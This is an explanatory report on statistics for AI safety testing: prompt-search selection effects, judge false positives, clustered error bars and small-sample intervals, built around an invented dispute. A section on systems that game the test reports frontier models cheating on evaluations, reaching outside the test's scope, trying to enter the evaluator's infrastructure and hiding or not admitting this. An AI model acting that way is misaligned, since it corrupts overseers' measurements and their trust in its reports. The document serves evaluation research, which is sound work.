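| Every prompt tried, word for word | How large the search was, and how many prompts reword the same scenario |
| Runs per prompt, with settings and seeds | Whether promising prompts got extra tries |
| Exact counts of successes and runs | Any rate or error bar |
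| Discarded scaffolds, tools and model versions | Which paths the testers tried and abandoned |
| Excluded runs, with reasons | Whether exclusions favoured one conclusion |
| The judge's version, instructions and cut-off | Whether a different judge would agree |
| The stopping rule and the date the testers wrote it | Whether results decided when the test ended |
| The systems on which the testers developed the prompts | Whether the search favoured or disadvantaged this system |

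The last entry is easy to overlook. If the testers developed a prompt on another model and then ran it unchanged on this system, the first 20 runs on this system are free of selection. If they developed the prompt on this system, the count is probably inflated, and comparing it with the count for a rival system on which nobody had tuned the prompt would be unfair.

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, wrote a 22-field reporting template for tests that find no harm, but most of it also suits positive findings. Its fields include the exact numbers of trials and harmful events in the same unit, the number of outputs per prompt, and the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, fixed in advance. They also include how often the procedure succeeds on a positive control, a system known to have the ability being tested. Without that success rate, a reader can't tell whether a test that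 found no harm was able to detect it.

The unit matters in cases like Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. In nine company documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate. She counts an adaptive campaign, in which an expert bases each prompt on the last result, as a single trial. By that rule, the testers in the dispute could count 200 prompts separately only if they had written them without looking at earlier results.

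Kaur's template has no field for abandoned set-ups. Vaccaro's is better on this point and includes questions about how many versions of a prompt the researchers tried, which models they used during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. *STREAM*, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, calls for the exact model version, the safeguards in force and results under alternative conditions. Testers may have good reasons to keep a working prompt secret. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body and publishing a statement from it, so testers who keep prompts secret should still report how many prompts and set-ups they tried.

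Gringras, for example, excluded 2,696 of the 62,808 responses collected and gave a reason for each group of exclusions. The excluded responses included 2,000 from the wrong version of Google's Gemini and 66 whose stored prompt belonged to a different question.

Researchers disagree more about whether testers should also fix their plan in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises researchers to commit to the test conditions and main measure beforehand and report every condition, including those where their method does not help. Gelman and Loken say advance plans would hardly be possible for most of their own projects, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at data. Gelman prefers to present all the relevant comparisons and analyse them together. Other critics think advance plans are pointless when an experiment costs a dollar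 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that a plan is more necessary in such cases, because cheap experiments make an unreported search easier.

A search for dangerous prompts has to adapt to its results, so a completely fixed plan suits it poorly. Vaccaro's staged plan seems a better fit. Under it, researchers write down in advance what they will change after each kind of result, such as using harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. A dishonest team could still search first and register its plan afterwards, but a full log would make the deception riskier.

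### When no record exists

A report that looks careful is weak evidence that the search behind it was careful. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents with different personas analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. Even so, 86% of their reports passed a separate AI review of the methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

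Readers can still work out how many prompts testers would have to try for luck to explain the result. If every prompt's true success rate is exactly 10%, testers need only 16 prompts for an even chance that at least one succeeds in 5 or more of its 20 runs. For the same chance of 12 or more successes in 20, they would need about 12 million prompts. Testers can try 16 prompts in an afternoon, so without a record the weaker result is almost no evidence about the limit. No plausible search would produce the stronger result by luck, even if the testers also tried several scaffolds. However, either result could still be wrong if the judge accepted failures as successes.

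Outsiders with access to the system can also try a range of reasonable set-ups. Miao and colleagues propose using AI agents to sample and log many plausible analyses of the same data, which could show whether a published conclusion is typical. Otherwise, the finding is best treated as exploratory until someone replicates it. Gelman and Loken describe a team of psychologists who found a large, significant effect and estimated that a replication had more than a 99% chance of confirming it. The team ran the replication before publishing and got a p-value of 0.59.

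A missing record matters least when the claim is only that a result is possible. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 is valid without a count of the prompts, but the researchers would have needed that count to say how easily an attacker could get the same result.

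## Checking that a flagged output is a real success

The counts in the invented dispute assume that the judge was right about all 4,000 outputs. Real judges make mistakes, and a long search makes them matter more, because testers keep the outputs that the judge flags and ignore the rest. If real successes are rare enough, the first output the judge flags will probably not be one.

### How a judge's errors change the count

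Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. (These are mistakes about single outputs, unlike the false positives of a statistical test.) For single runs, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that testers will observe on average:

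observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the system in the dispute never completes the forbidden task. The observed success rate then equals the judge's false positive rate. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs produces about 40 false hits in 4,000 runs, and one that wrongly flags 5% produces about 200, which matches the testers' overall result. If the judge's mistakes fall at random, the chance that some prompt does as well as the testers' best one is again about 40%. A judge with a 5% false positive rate could therefore have produced both the testers' 5% overall and the 25% for their best prompt from a system that cannot do the task.

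A 1% error rate is much less likely to explain the best prompt's 5 hits. If the errors are independent, the chance that any of the 200 prompts gets 5 false hits is below 1 in 3,000. But outputs from one prompt tend to share a format and style, so a judge that wrongly counts one of them as a success may do the same for all five.

Best-of-*k* scoring makes judge errors far more damaging, because wrongly flagging a single output makes a failed task count as a success. With 392 outputs per task, as in the study that reported a success rate of 0.89, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, with independent errors, would count about 98% of tasks as successes even if every output were harmless.

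As real successes become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of flagged outputs. The table shows this for a judge that flags 90% of real successes and 1% of failures.

| True success rate | Observed rate | Share of hits that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23% | 3% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 92% |

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which is about estimating how much content breaks a platform's rules, also concludes that the judge's false positive rate dominates the error in the measured rate when violations are rare. The judge's ability to recognise real cases matters much less.

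Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed the effect on mathematics problems. Models tried each problem repeatedly, an automatic checker marked the answers, and human experts re-marked a sample of those that passed. The experts rejected 28% of these answers when the problem had taken two attempts, 35% when it had taken three or four, and 49% when it had taken five to eight. A second automatic judge is a poor substitute for a person, since the better of two language models that re-marked answers found only about half as many errors as the experts.

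### How reliable flagged outputs are in practice

In safety testing, the share of false hits can be higher still. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. That result exaggerates how bad judges are in general, because people labelled only outputs that one judge had already flagged. It is still relevant to a prompt search, which also returns only outputs that a judge has flagged.

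The labellers counted an output as harmful if the model complied with the request, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice. The share of outputs that would support a claim about dangerous ability is therefore probably below 22%. Using several judges did not prevent errors either, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 flagged outputs. The paper concluded that best-of-*k* scores often suffered less from false positives than one-shot scores, because most successful requests had several harmful outputs among the *k*. Many flagged outputs on a task are much stronger evidence of a real success than one, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* advises testers to collect several per task. The extra outputs add less evidence if the judge could be making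 the same mistake each time.

Long runs are especially hard to judge. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on recordings of AI systems operating a computer, and 88% of the judges' errors were false positives, in which they marked a failed run as a success. The false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% once a run passed 16 steps, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that the system had completed the whole task. Many tests for dangerous cyber abilities take more than 16 steps.

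A judge's error rates can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives an observed rate of 0.46. On the second, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 0.60. The second system looks more dangerous, although the two are equally safe. The example is artificial, but they cite an earlier study in which two judges often classified one of Claude 2.1's typical safe responses as harmful and rarely made that mistake with other models. A judge's overall accuracy on one system is therefore not enough to support a threshold claim about another.

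### Real outputs that do not show the ability

An output can meet the stated criterion and still be poor evidence, because the system may have met it without the ability in question. Most simply, the system may have guessed or given a default response that happened to be right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In many of those tasks, the right response was to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged.

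A prompt or scaffold can also supply the hard part of a task, as when a researcher did the web browsing for GPT-4 in the CAPTCHA case. Testers sometimes do this by accident. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a fault in the network's set-up let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the fault probably did not make the task easy. The runs still tested breaking in from outside less than the designers intended.

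Memorised answers are a third source of doubtful hits. In OpenAI's scores, reprinted by the security firm Penligent, GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on a public test of exploiting software flaws but 39.0% on an internal version covering June to August 2026. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that OpenAI built the internal version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cut-off. Some of the gap may come from harder problems, but the 39% is much better evidence that the model can exploit unfamiliar flaws.

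Whether a remembered answer should count as a success depends on the claim. A novice who gets a working recipe is equally dangerous whether the model remembered it or worked it out. But OpenAI's Critical threshold can depend on finding unknown flaws, and a remembered exploit is no evidence that the model can find them.

### Systems that game the test

Systems also sometimes break a test's rules to get a passing score. In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of tests in which a model has to find hidden text by breaking into a simulated computer system. AISI defined cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to take a shortcut to the goal that the task should not allow. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates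 from AISI's charts.

| Model | Share of runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test, and probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure.

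These figures count all attempts to cheat, successful or not, and are lower bounds because the automatic monitor may have missed some. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, and AISI suspects that training methods matter more than capability.

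Testers cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating. When AISI asked, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

Hamin and Edelman, of the American testing body CAISI, instead counted the runs that models passed by cheating. In their 2025 review of old test logs, these made up 0.3% of runs on one public cyber test and at least 4.8% on an internal one. In the internal test, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the scoring program counted this as a success. If models cheated successfully in 4.8% of runs in the invented dispute, that would account for about 192 of the testers'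 200 hits.

How evaluators score attempts in which the model cheated can decide an evaluation's result. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

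*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires three conditions for rejecting a hit: the test exposed a shortcut, the system used it, and the scoring gave credit for the result. If a system opens a hidden answer file but the file does not affect what it submits, the success still counts. In one case that met all three conditions, the task mentioned a publicly documented best solution to a sorting problem. The agent submitted that solution with no sign of having searched for one, and received full marks. Where scores with and without a shortcut could be compared, the shortcut had added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

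### Checks before reporting a rate

Testers should start by having subject experts read every hit, including the full transcript of what the system did. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* now requires transcripts for all passing runs on that test, and scores a run zero if it found its solution on the internet. In the invented dispute, the experts would have 200 transcripts to read, and the five from the best prompt matter most. If one of those five is false, the prompt has 4 successes in 20 runs, and its p-value against the 10% limit rises from 0.043 to 0.13 before any correction for the search.

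The experts should also read a random sample of the outputs that the judge did not flag, preferably mixed in with the flagged ones so that they don't know which is which. Otherwise the review can only lower the count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a judge that misses most successes can report a rate near zero whatever the true rate is, so leaving out the unflagged outputs can hide real danger. The sample has to be fairly large. If the experts read 100 of the 3,800 unflagged outputs and find no successes, up to about 3% of them, or more than 110 runs, could still be successes. Reading 300 would lower that limit to about 1%, or 38 runs.

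Similar arithmetic applies to flaws in the test itself. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that if readers notice 80% of flaws, about 75 transcripts with no sign of a flaw are enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. An automatic scanner that detects half of the flaws would need about 120.

Next, the testers should run the same procedure on a system that they know lacks the ability. *GoldiBench* (2026), a test of photo and media editing, did this with a random search over the editing tools. The search passed 3–6% of tasks, while GPT-6.1 passed 45–88%, so guessing explains little of the model's score. *CogArena* (2026) tightened two of its criteria, replaced one and dropped another after a script that pressed random keys passed them too easily. In the dispute, hits from a system that cannot do the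 task would point to a fault in the judge or the set-up, and would weaken the case that the search found anything special about the accused system.

A system that refuses everything is a poor control for judge error, because a plain refusal is easy to judge. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) scored images that a model had made for one prompt against the criteria for another, and counted every pass as a false positive. Testers can add this check for text, although an answer to the wrong question is still easier to reject than a nearly correct answer.

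Finally, the testers can correct the observed rate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives an estimate that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from outputs that people have labelled, and including the uncertainty in those estimates in the final error bar. This uncertainty matters a great deal when successes are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge of whether two review comments were similar recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. If the judge in the dispute had done equally well on the same numbers of outputs, the observed 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 2.2%. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, so the true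 rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. The testers would need many more labelled failures to narrow that range.

The correction also requires a judge that does better than chance, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's true and false positive rates are close together. Best-of-*k* scoring brings them closer. With 392 tries and a 1% error rate on single outputs, the judge flags at least one output in 98% of harmless tasks and nearly all harmful ones. The formula divides by the difference between these rates, about 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 50 points in the corrected rate. Testers who want a best-of-*k* rate should therefore correct the judge's verdicts on single outputs before combining them.

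## Computing error bars when prompts and runs are related

Even if experts have confirmed every success, a success rate is an estimate. The same prompts would give a slightly different count on another day, and another team would have written different prompts. An error bar shows how much this chance variation could have moved the result. The textbook formula treats every run as independent evidence, which makes the bar too narrow when many runs share a prompt or many prompts share a scenario.

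### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Suppose the testers could repeat their whole experiment many times. The success rate would vary between repetitions, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation (it is the standard deviation of the estimate). For a success rate *p* from *n* independent runs, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The invented dispute has 4,000 runs and a rate of 5%, which gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points.

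A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 4.3% to 5.7%. If that interval were right, the developer could be confident that the average rate is far below the 10% limit.

Readers often confuse standard error bars with 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, observes that when AI companies draw error bars at all, they usually draw one standard error on each side, often without a label. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time.

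### Why 20 runs of one prompt may not be 20 trials

Twenty runs of one prompt count as 20 independent trials when testers estimate that prompt's own success rate, provided each run starts afresh with a new seed. They provide far less information about the average success rate over all the prompts a user might write, because all 20 runs share whatever makes this prompt strong or weak.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation between runs of the same question, from data noise, which comes from having only some of the possible questions. More runs reduce only the prediction noise. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the questions' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and six runs cut it by five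 ninths. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds. After the first few runs, writing new prompts reduces the error more than rerunning old ones.

Rewordings of one scenario have the same weakness. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small model's score had a standard error of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points on 100 problems made up of ten versions of each of ten templates. The textbook 95% intervals had about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

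Runs can also depend on each other because they share tools and services. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, time limits and outside services among the causes of variation between runs. If a service fails for an hour, every run in that hour may fail too, whatever its prompt. Testers can check for this if they log the time of each run.

### Miller's clustered standard error

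Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, adapted a standard correction from the social sciences. He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The test's authors may have drawn the questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. His formula is

clustered SE = √(SE² + *S* / *n*²)

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the total number of scores, and *S* measures how far scores in the same cluster move together. For each pair of scores in a cluster, the product of their differences from the overall average is positive if both scores are above average or both are below, and negative if they are on opposite sides. *S* is the sum of these products over every pair in every cluster, with each pair counted twice (once in each order).

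Here are six scores from two prompts, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.5, so the ordinary SE² is 0.5 × 0.5 / 6, or 0.042, and the ordinary standard error is 0.204. Every score for prompt A is 0.5 above average and every score for prompt B is 0.5 below it, so each product is 0.25. Each prompt has six ordered pairs of runs, so there are 12 products and *S* is 3. Dividing by *n*², or 36, gives 0.083. The clustered standard error is √(0.042 + 0.083), or 0.354. The ordinary formula gives the same value for one success in two independent trials, because runs of the same prompt always agree here and the second and third runs add no information.

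On real tests, Miller found that the correction ranged from slight to very large.

| Test | What the clusters are | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one mathematics problem | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means the variance is about nine times as large, so DROP's 9,622 questions give an estimate of the average score only about as precise as 1,000 unrelated questions would.

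Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. Testers should average the runs of each question first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. In the invented dispute, they would use 200 prompt averages instead of 4,000 separate results.

In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a later comparison of models' research proposals, correcting for clustering widened the intervals by only 11% to 27% and left the ranking of the models unchanged. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the correction made almost no difference for votes from the Arena website, where people rarely reuse a prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes a mixed-effects model instead, which estimates a separate shift in scores for each cluster but assumes that scores are equally correlated within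 every cluster. If its results differ from those of Miller's method, that assumption may be wrong.

Related prompts can help when testers compare two systems. If they run a weaker reference system on the same 200 prompts and take the difference for each prompt, whatever makes a prompt easy or hard for both systems largely cancels out. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, points out that widening the error bars for clustering would adjust them in the wrong direction for such a comparison.

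### The design effect

Testers can estimate the loss of information with a simpler formula from survey research. The design effect is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every observation were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. For clusters of equal size, it is approximately

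1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. *ρ* is 0 if every prompt has the same true success rate, and 1 if each prompt either always works or never does. The effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect. The corrected standard error is the ordinary standard error multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

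In a variant of the invented dispute, the prompts differ a good deal, with *ρ* = 0.3. With 20 runs per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 4,000 runs are equivalent to about 597 independent ones. The standard error of the 5% rate grows from 0.34 to 0.89 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 4.3–5.7% to about 3.3–6.7%. The developer's average is still below the limit, but it is less precise than it looked.

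The loss depends heavily on how the testers divide their runs, as the table shows for the same 4,000 runs and *ρ*.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.34 points |
| 800 | 5 | 2.2 | 1,818 | 0.51 points |
| 200 | 20 | 6.7 | 597 | 0.89 points |
| 40 | 100 | 30.7 | 130 | 1.91 points |

No matter how many times the testers rerun a prompt, its runs count as at most 1/*ρ* independent runs when estimating the average. With *ρ* = 0.3, the limit is about 3.3 runs per prompt, or about 667 for all 200 prompts.

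In practice *ρ* varies widely. *Who Gets Named* found 0.258 with 20 runs per prompt, so its 2,400 runs were worth only 407 independent ones. Versions of one template in Qiu's study had a *ρ* of about 0.74, so ten of them counted as about 1.3 separate problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, tasks from the same code repository had a typical *ρ* of only 0.03 to 0.04. Judges can be even more repetitive than the systems they judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had a model rate the same answer ten times. On one benchmark *ρ* was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones.

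Testers should therefore estimate *ρ* from their own runs. In the original dispute, *ρ* cannot be as high as 0.3, because no prompt had more than 5 successes out of 20. Even the most uneven spread of 200 successes within that limit gives a *ρ* of about 0.17.

Qiu also checked whether the design effect can predict an evaluation's standard error in advance. For ten versions of each of ten templates, the textbook formula predicted a standard error 2.77 times that of 100 separate templates, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The formula assumes an endless supply of templates, but the test has a limited stock, and a sample that uses much of that stock varies less. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

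The method worked less well for best-of-*k* rates than for one-shot rates. When Qiu widened the 95% intervals by the square root of the design effect, they contained the true one-shot rate 93% to 98% of the time. With ten templates, they contained the true best-of-16 rate only 76% of the time. Testers who report best-of-*k* rates from clustered prompts should warn readers that the intervals may be too narrow.

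### Choosing the level when clusters contain clusters

Runs are grouped by prompt, and prompts are often grouped by scenario. Suppose the 200 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 20 scenarios, and the correlation is 0.3 between two runs of the same prompt and 0.2 between runs of different rewordings of one scenario. Each run then has 19 others from its own prompt and 180 from the other nine rewordings, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 + 180 × 0.2, or 42.7. The 4,000 runs therefore give about as much information as 94 independent runs. The standard error is 2.25 points, compared with 0.89 if the testers clustered only by prompt.

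MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) write in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that clustering at too fine a level generally produces far too many false positives, and that the problem gets worse as the clusters grow. They add that clustering at too coarse a level makes intervals needlessly wide and can also produce some false positives, especially when there are few clusters. A common rule is to use the coarsest feasible level. A more cautious rule is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error.

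Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the data alone cannot determine whether to cluster standard errors. They say researchers should cluster if they drew their sample in clusters and the population contains clusters outside the sample, or if they assigned a treatment to whole clusters. In one simulated data set, the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. The ordinary one was correct because the sample was drawn at random from a population whose 100 clusters were all represented.

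For a prompt search, the level of clustering therefore depends on the claim. If the testers want to generalise to scenarios they did not write, they should cluster by scenario. If the claim covers only these 200 prompts, only the variation between runs adds error. With *ρ* = 0.3, the standard error would then be about 0.29 points, slightly less than the ordinary formula gives.

It is easy to miss a level of grouping among prompts. Qiu first used one set of templates to estimate *ρ* and a separate set to check the prediction. But templates of different difficulty came from the same original questions, so in each split 28 to 37 questions contributed templates to both sets. When Qiu split by original question instead, the results for one-shot rates hardly changed, but the intervals for best-of-16 rates did slightly worse.

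### When there are only a few clusters

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and they can change sharply with a single result. If one success in the six-score table moves from prompt A to prompt B, so that A has two successes and B has one, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 0.118. This is a third of its previous value and well below the ordinary standard error of 0.204.

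Researchers disagree about how many clusters are enough. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) reports rules of thumb from 20, when all clusters are the same size, to 42, and notes that unequal clusters require more. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50. According to that paper, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12% when there are only 11 to 20 clusters.

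The bootstrap, a popular alternative, draws many new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. For clustered data, testers have to draw whole clusters. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which had 84 outputs for each of 20 items, one p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18 under a cluster bootstrap. The effect pointed the same way in 99.5% of the resamples, but a few resamples had very unstable standard errors. A bootstrap also cannot make up for clusters missing from the sample. When Qiu took 40 software tasks from two repositories, the bootstrap's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, there was only one cluster to draw, and the intervals never contained the true score.

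MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a more demanding formula for small numbers of clusters, which removes each cluster in turn and measures how far the estimate moves. For the original six-score table, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.354. They also suggest reporting the estimates with each cluster removed, so that readers can see whether the result depends mainly on one cluster. In a prompt search, this would show whether a 5% average comes almost entirely from one scenario.

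Another solution is to borrow *ρ*, for example from a pilot study or published results on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were usually enough to predict the error for a typical new one. But *ρ* can differ between systems, so a borrowed value is only a guide. The best solution is usually to write more scenarios and run each prompt fewer times.

### Intervals for small samples

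The usual formula fails for a different reason on the best prompt, which has only 20 runs. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

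The formula goes wrong partly because it uses the observed rate to estimate that rate's error. If a system fails in all 20 runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. When the observed rate is near 0% or 100%, the interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%. Threshold tests are especially prone to both problems because dangerous outputs are often rare. Bowyer and colleagues do not give an exact sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the case. They recommend methods that work for both small and large samples.

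Three alternatives are in common use. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate instead of the observed one. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities directly. For 5 successes in 20, its lower limit is the true rate at which 5 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which 5 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible.

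| Method | 95% interval for 5 successes in 20 runs | Excludes 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 6.0% to 44.0% | No |
| Wilson | 11.2% to 46.9% | Yes |
| Exact | 8.7% to 49.1% | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11.3% to 47.2% | Yes |

The prompt's rate is very uncertain under every method, but only some of their intervals exclude 10%, the threshold that decides the dispute. Choosing a method after seeing the count therefore adds another forking path. The earlier p-value of 0.043 is consistent with the exact interval because it came from a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The matching one-sided exact lower limit is 10.4%.

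Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and consider the exact one wider than necessary. But there is a case for the exact interval when an accusation could take a product off the market, because its coverage never falls below 95% if the runs are independent. The uniform prior is also hard to defend for this prompt, because it gives the same weight to a true rate of 90% as to one of 5%, although the other 199 prompts succeeded only 4.9% of the time on average. None of the intervals in the table corrects for the testers having picked this prompt because it did well.

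A developer who reports no successes in 20 runs cannot rule out a rate above the limit, because the Wilson interval for that result is 0% to 16%.

Free software, such as the package that *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes, calculates the Wilson and exact intervals, but both intervals assume independent results. They suit repeated runs of one prompt but not all 4,000 runs pooled together. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for clustered data, Miller's formula also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size.

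Testers also can't solve the problem by putting the effective sample size into the exact formula. Kaur points out that the exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials, while an effective sample size is an approximation and usually not a whole number. She recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside a second interval from a model that allows for clustering.

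Before computing an error bar, it must be clear whether the rate is per prompt or per response. Claude 2 had 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, for which Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. If the prompts are independent, that interval is sound for the rate per prompt, with five responses to each, but a user who sends a prompt once is concerned with the rate per response. If a prompt counted when any of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic noted that in one of the four cases the model went wrong in about half of its responses, so responses to the same prompt were clearly not independent.

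### When each prompt depends on the last

All these methods assume that the testers chose their prompts without looking at earlier results. In an adaptive search, the hundredth prompt depends partly on the results of the first 99, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would have to start the search over, with a different expert or seed and no information from the first. She thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting prompts within a campaign as separate trials.

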